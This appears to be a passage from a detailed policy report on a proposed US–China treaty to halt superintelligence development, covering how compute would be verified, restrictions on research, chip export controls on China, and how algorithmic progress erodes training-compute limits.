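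| 1,000 | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | Compulsory reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Compulsory reports, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Compulsory reports, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring | Compulsory reports, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

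Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts, and a data centre housing them might draw 14 in total. It needs a large building and its own electrical substation, and satellites can detect its heat. Someone could disguise it as another facility that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, so inspectors would visit those too.

A site with 1,000 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts, so satellites are much less useful for finding it. Investigators would compare sales records from chip and server makers with what owners had declared, and interview the people who build and cool data centers. For sites with around 100 chips, the search would become ordinary police work, with officers posing as buyers or sellers and watching repair shops and smugglers. The government would also offer to buy chips, or to subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to monitored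 sites. Chip makers could add location tracking to security updates, but owners could refuse to install them.

According to the paper, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 are, and those below 100 are expected to be quite difficult to find. Smuggling makes mid-sized clusters harder to find, because sales records lead investigators only to the front company that bought the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One percent of them in a single building could do enough computation to reach the upper limit in under two days.

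For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips and waiting for old ones to become a negligible share of the total. Whether someone could carry out a forbidden run depends on the absolute number of chips outside the system.

### Secret state projects

Most of these methods assume the government wants to find the chips. If it is hiding them, its police won't look, and its records may be false.

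The draft therefore lets the United States and China check on each other independently. Each would use its own satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Governments would promise not to interfere with this surveillance and to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

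Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, beginning with the memory and the processor. The council could cap annual production. A secret project would then have to rely mainly on chips made before the agreement or on a hidden advanced-chip factory, which would be very hard to build.

These measures would make a secret site with 100,000 chips very risky for the government that built it, but a site with 5,000 chips would be less risky. In about 23 days, the smaller site could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would not produce anything close to the 2026 frontier with 2023 methods, but it might with much better ones, so the danger of a small secret site depends on whether research continues.

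### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or to evade the compute limits
- better techniques for making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

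The stated reason for the restriction is the speed of progress. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers would become a concern. A single discovery could also reduce the compute needed faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress by the same estimate.

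Each country would enforce the restriction by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and accepting American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The number of researchers seemed manageable in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to frontier development.

The United States has restricted ideas before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The government also treated encryption as a military export until 1996, but had already failed to keep the RSA algorithm from spreading.

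The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to verify, but the compute limits cannot last long without it, because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. Nuclear weapons research is only a partial precedent, since a physicist with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, while an AI researcher with a better method can manage with fewer chips. AI systems are also taking over some of the researchers' work, so counting and interviewing people will reveal less each year. The ban would probably stop most open research, since most scientists want to publish and keep legal jobs, but it would be much less reliable against a small, government-backed team.

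### Countries that stay out or leave

A deal between the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before another country caught up, so the draft gives other countries reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while sellers would normally have to refuse to sell to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members decided to end that too.

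Such an agreement would reverse current American policy. China would gain much freer access to foreign chips, which gives it a strong incentive to sign, and the United States would give up its main tool for slowing a rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement gives up the American lead in AI.

If a member or an outsider tried to build superintelligence, the other members would start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. A government that used force would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but outsiders would not have agreed to this.

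Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that governments already act this way when they feel threatened, and that clear rules would deter violations and limit abuse. That may be right for weaker countries, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of attack would be far less believable against Russia or India, and least believable against the United States or China, whose compliance matters most.

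A member could also withdraw openly, with little warning. The draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. If it expelled the inspectors instead, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s in about 12 days. The warning time is this short because the draft leaves chips in place so that people can go on using AI. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen it to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues mention some intermediate options, such as switches that let each side disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Without such a measure, the agreement would depend on every major power wanting to stay in it.

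### Surveillance and lost benefits

The agreement would give governments a register of large computers, lists of AI researchers and the power to pause training runs. A repressive government could use these against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence with little oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

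The comparison is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race to superintelligence, but less persuasive if the alternative is milder, such as domestic licensing with independent courts. The safeguards on the council's greatest powers are also weak. The agreement has no expiry date, only the council can amend it, and the council reviews its own members' use of force. Monitoring private sites does have precedent in the United States, where nuclear power plants have resident government inspectors and slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present.

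During a halt, people would keep today's models, and developers could still build specialised ones. People would lose the benefits of future general-purpose models, and that loss would grow with the length of the halt, which could last decades. The draft leaves open the conditions for ending the halt, but suggests requiring a research field with years of success at making AI reliably follow human intentions, and broad agreement that its methods would work for superintelligence. Either the United States or China could keep the limits in force by refusing to amend them.

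Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of this safety research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may be too untrustworthy for anyone to rely on their solutions. This is a good reason to design an agreement that can last for decades, but it doesn't show that decades are necessary. Scher and colleagues also think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

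### A higher cap or a joint project

A higher limit, such as a ban only on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, would be much easier to enforce. At the speeds in the MIRI plan, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that limit, and 100,000 would need about four months. Inspectors could concentrate on sites visible to satellites, and universities could keep their small clusters. The public would also lose far fewer benefits.

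Under a high cap, developers could still train models with 50 times GPT-4's compute and keep improving their methods. The cap therefore suits people who want to slow the largest projects and gain time for regulation, but it is much less useful to people who believe the next few generations of models could be fatal.

Another approach is to allow one project and ban the rest. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a complete ban. The members would still have to find everyone else's chips, and whoever ran the project would hold extraordinary power. Scher and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that a joint project doesn't solve this problem. They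 do think a monitored international project could later be one of the conditions for lifting the halt.

### Lessons from arms control

Nuclear inspections show that an international body can monitor a large civilian industry. The IAEA oversees more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It has also relied on governments' intelligence to find undeclared work, as in Iran and North Korea. The MIRI plan would divide the work in the same way, with routine monitoring at known sites and national intelligence to find undeclared activity.

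The record on compliance is more mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and then tested a bomb in 2006. The world has lived with those failures, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, an AI treaty could not allow even one.

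Nuclear material is easier to inspect for than AI chips. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and civilian reactors don't need weapons-grade material. An AI chip uses the same circuits for permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors would have to learn what it is computing as well as where it is. Scher and colleagues expect this to require people on site for now, because remote checks are not yet secure enough. If inspectors couldn't verify what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

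The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer match, because both leading powers had to limit themselves. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side retired more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But the treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and at the current pace AI developers would train several generations of models in that time.

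The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin with clusters above 10,000 chips and add smaller ones as inspectors gained experience. This is more realistic than a 120-day deadline for every cluster, though it would give cheats more time to hide their chips.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

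No government has proposed anything close to the MIRI draft. In its *Summary*, MIRI expects countries to approach it in stages. First, the United States and China would renounce some uses of AI, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. After these steps, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them together.

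Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to act when they addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei warned that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their proposals centred on human control, international testing standards and preventing misuse, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). Such standards could support a later agreement, but they fall far short of a halt.

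Three days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Officials who say "super intelligence" may now mean AI in general, which could cause confusion in any negotiation over a ban.

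Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its chip controls. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview, he said American companies needed to keep their lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

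The incident channel and the military understanding resemble early steps in MIRI's sequence. The Chip Security Act, if it becomes law, would add some tracking of exported American chips. The two governments have announced no plan to notify each other of training runs, and Bessent's remarks suggest that Washington still sees chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

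Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Burnham has warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches the ability to improve itself without human control, but his four aims include no limit on training and no duty to declare chips.

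The compact could still provide some of what a stricter agreement would need, especially independent experts with access to developers' work. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, so they will at least take part in the discussions.

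## Have chip export controls slowed AI in China?

Chip export controls have probably slowed AI in China, but nobody can measure by how much, because nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like today without the US restrictions. The first broad controls came in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so every trend since then reflects both the controls and a worldwide rush into AI.

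Other countries don't make good comparisons either, because access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model. The French company Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Alibaba's Qwen3, released the month before, scored 139, according to Epoch AI.

The main alternative explanation for China's lag is that its AI companies have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Z.ai, one of the best-known Chinese developers, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That would buy 3,500 H100s at $30,000 each. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed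 the labs' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer paying customers. Lack of capital explains less in 2026 than before, at least for Z.ai, whose market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July.

Beijing has also restricted purchases of American chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not "let them buy the chips". For much of 2026, Chinese policy therefore limited H200 sales more than US controls did. But Beijing wants to depend less on American suppliers partly because Washington has shown that it will cut off supply, so some of this shortage is an indirect effect of the controls.

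The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* comes closest to estimating what China would have without the controls. It calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies had bought, made or smuggled in nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a year of such sales would have more than doubled their stock.

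### Chinese chip production

The evidence is strongest for hardware, because analysts can trace the shortage to parts and machines that the controls restrict. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips are equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year of about 23 million H100 equivalents. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, the figure is no more than 6%.

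Controls on lithography machines account for part of the difference. They prevent SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, from printing circuits as dense as TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

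High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch AI's middle estimates for Huawei's 2026 production show how little of it uses Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

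Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Huawei depends heavily on this stockpile because its 910C chip, which uses foreign HBM, provides more than a third of the computing power it will produce this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, while Nvidia could make the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

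The controls have also affected Huawei's designs. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei made the processors smaller, probably because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. The 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the older 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. By that measure the 950DT is slower than the 910C, although it reads memory faster.

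#### The Horinger data center

Cottier and Bye calculate that Huawei's Horinger site had about 113,000 working Ascend chips in November 2026, based on satellite images of its cooling units and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Those chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

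Horinger's power use suggests that chips are a bigger problem than electricity. The site uses 170 megawatts for computing (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026), while Colossus 2 uses about 946 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so it gets about 40% as much computation from each megawatt.

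National figures also suggest that China is not short of places to put AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers and the United States has 56. That is more than two-fifths of the American capacity, while China's AI compute, as estimated from customs records, is about one-seventh of the American total. The comparison is rough because many of these data centers do ordinary computing.

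More large sites are planned. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip is half as powerful as an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is today. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### The gap between models

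The effect on models is much less clear. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the best American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that varied between four and 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. In July, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

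Other measures made the gap look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index described the gap in April as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

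Percentages can mislead because the best models from both countries now get nearly full marks on many older tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (unpublished programming tasks) | 42% | 61% | 78% |
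| ExploitBench (public hacking tasks) | 21% | 38% | 41% |

GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but gets little more than half of GPT-5.5's score on PortBench. PortBench is better evidence of general ability because its questions are unpublished, so developers can't train a model on them.

The same disagreement arose after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). British and American government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment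 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The gap between the best American and Chinese models appeared to widen in late 2026. On 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points more than the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, which scored 47. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) notes that the gap was 4 points in January. Artificial Analysis had since made its test harder, with more unpublished questions and complex tasks, which probably explains part of the change. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a gap of 11 to 12 points for a different Chinese model four days earlier, so the size of the gap also depends on which models the comparison includes.

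Nobody has converted the December scores into months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, which would still be within the range seen from 2023 to 2025. A gap that has moved up and down within that range for three years is weak evidence for any effect of the controls. It does rule out the strongest claims on both sides, because Chinese developers are still competing but have not taken the lead.

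A chip shortage could matter more from now on, because AI systems are doing more of the research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models rose from under 1% to 26%. The amount of AI agents' time that OpenAI's researchers use each day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. Agents run on chips, so a company short of chips would have fewer agents to do research. If this is why American models pulled ahead in the autumn, the gap should keep growing in 2027.

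### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese cloud companies have suffered most from the shortage, and several have acknowledged its effects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, described the difficulty of buying domestic chips in a report carried by Egypt Independent: "Their problem is they can't get the volume."

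Others are more optimistic about Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is accurate, Chinese hardware can already train large models, though not necessarily as quickly or cheaply as Nvidia's.

Executives may blame chips for a disappointing model, or praise Chinese chips to win state support, so their companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Chinese labs are using more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Few of them would pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply enough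 good ones.

### Do the controls strengthen China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives Huawei money and experience. AI developers report faults in its chips and software, and Huawei fixes them. On this view, the improved chips attract more customers, until China no longer needs American chips and the controls have no effect.

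In October 2025, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were running popular models and beginning to train new ones. In June 2026, China announced a plan to spend about $295 billion on data centers over five years, with at least 80% domestic hardware, according to EnkiAI's *China AI Data Center Expansion*. The plan would guarantee Huawei and its Chinese competitors a large market whatever Nvidia offers.

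Extra customers don't help Huawei, which already has more demand than it can meet and lacks memory and advanced lithography machines, both of which the controls restrict. China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, so it would probably have continued without the controls, though perhaps with less urgency. Without them, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory, and its chips would be better than they are now.

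The argument is more convincing for software. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and they improve when skilled developers have to use them. Epoch AI accepts that this could make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest.

The memory shortage should also ease. Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

lead in computing power = lead in usable memory × lead in computing power per unit of memory

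Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times for 2028 (11 × 9). China narrows the memory gap quickly, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but close to the entire world's stock at the end of 2025. The controls therefore seem to hold China back for the rest of this decade but make its chip industry more independent afterwards. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial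 revolution did.

### Efficient methods and ways around the controls

Chinese developers may also have learned to use compute more efficiently because chips were scarce. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as much. Kimi scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150. DW describes the Chinese approach as building many open models on "good enough" technology.

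It is hard to know how much of this efficiency the controls caused. American companies also have a strong reason to use chips efficiently, since they spend billions on them. Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so American labs can adopt them and run them on far more hardware. The savings also don't always reach customers. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, about five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 15 points higher.

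Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, or training on another model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close through "large-scale distillation attacks" and loopholes in the export rules. Anthropic competes with these labs and has lobbied for tighter controls, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also lists distillation, along with smuggling and remote access, among the ways Chinese developers cope with their shortage of compute. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is widely accepted in the industry and that American companies are using the issue to accuse China of theft.

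Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model, makes the effect of the controls harder to see. It can save the developer much of the compute the rival used, but it can only copy abilities the rival has already released. It may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its other scores would predict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together to stop the practice. If they succeed and Chinese models fall further behind, that would suggest that distillation had been hiding part of the controls' effect.

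Smuggling and foreign rental weaken the controls more directly. By ChinaTalk's count, they supplied just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies. The controls have therefore had less effect than they would have had if fully enforced, but they still restrict access to chips. Chinese companies would have little reason to use front companies and distant data centers if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home. The November 2026 rule on rented compute will provide a partial test, since it restricts the larger of these two sources while leaving most other conditions unchanged.

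### The worldwide pace

Slowing AI in China doesn't necessarily slow AI worldwide. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so Nvidia can usually sell the chips it can't sell in China to other buyers. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, with the controls in force throughout. It also found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

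Even if the chips denied to China were never made, the industry would be delayed only briefly. If the controls stopped Nvidia from making three million additional H200s for China in 2026, it would make 23 million H100-equivalents that year. Without the controls, it would make 26 million, or 13% more. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the industry would make up that difference in about seven weeks. The actual delay is probably shorter, because much of the memory and factory capacity would go into chips for other customers.

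The controls may speed up the most advanced work by moving chips from companies that are behind to companies that are ahead. A cluster in Texas that trains the next frontier model advances AI more than the same cluster would if a developer used it to catch up. But the controls also limit how many chips Chinese factories can add to the world's supply, and a secure American lead could make it easier for American companies to slow down voluntarily. The supply effect is small for now, and companies have not yet used their lead to slow down on any large scale.

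Anyone who wants to slow AI everywhere therefore needs a different rule, such as a limit on the total number of chips made or on how companies use them. Export controls can support such a limit by keeping most chips in countries that enforce it. But having more compute than a rival isn't enough to make a worldwide limit work, because the limit depends on how much compute exists outside the system. If Huawei made 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030, it would be far behind Nvidia, but 1% of that output could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two and a half days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

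SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still make nearly all the memory that AI chips need, so governments could enforce a production limit today largely through three companies in South Korea and the United States. Once Chinese memory makers supply memory for millions of AI chips a year, enforcing the same limit would require Beijing to let inspectors into its factories.

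## How long would a compute limit hold as AI methods improve?

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training would probably lose most of its force within one to three years, unless governments also restricted research or kept lowering the limit. The cause is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years

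today's equivalent of a run at the limit = limit × gᵗ

With threefold progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today, which is more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their draft treaty's limit would become more capable, "potentially much more". To give constant protection, the limit would have to fall:

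limit after t years = original limit ÷ gᵗ

If methods improve threefold each year, the treaty's 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip in about 2.5 years (log 16 ÷ log 3). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to under $2 million in three years.

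### Estimates of the rate

The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to the results of past language models. Their 95% interval was 1.5 to 64 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts the serious criticism that this work assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could greatly lower or raise the estimate. Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

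*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability scale and compared models' scores with their training compute. It found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 9 a year among frontier models, with estimates from 3 to 40. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest, suggesting that catch-up progress might be 60 times a year.

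Much of this spread comes from what each estimate includes. Gundlach holds training data and model size fixed, which leaves out the gains from better data that Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's score falls, and developers who are catching up can use distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

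| Estimate | Progress per year | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three years | Time for a 16-chip limit to fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 years |
| Ho's current best guess | 10× | 10²⁷ | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, catching up only | 60× | Beyond any existing model | 8 months |

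The catch-up rate matters if a halt leaves existing models in service, because a developer breaking the halt could train its own model on their outputs. It stops mattering once that developer's model is as good as the best one available to copy.

If AI methods became 10 times more efficient each year, regulators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ operations to 10²¹ within three years to keep restricting the same capabilities. One H100 could do that much computation in 29 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, so regulators could not enforce the limit by searching for large clusters. The higher thresholds in European and American law would have to fall at the same rate.

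### Loss and price are different measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released data on the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

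Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so methods are not necessarily improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is a good guide to how quickly a capability becomes affordable. It is a poor guide to how quickly a training limit erodes, because it tracks the cost of running a model, which falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits as well as when methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that such costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After comparing only open models, to control for competition,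 and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall a year to better methods.

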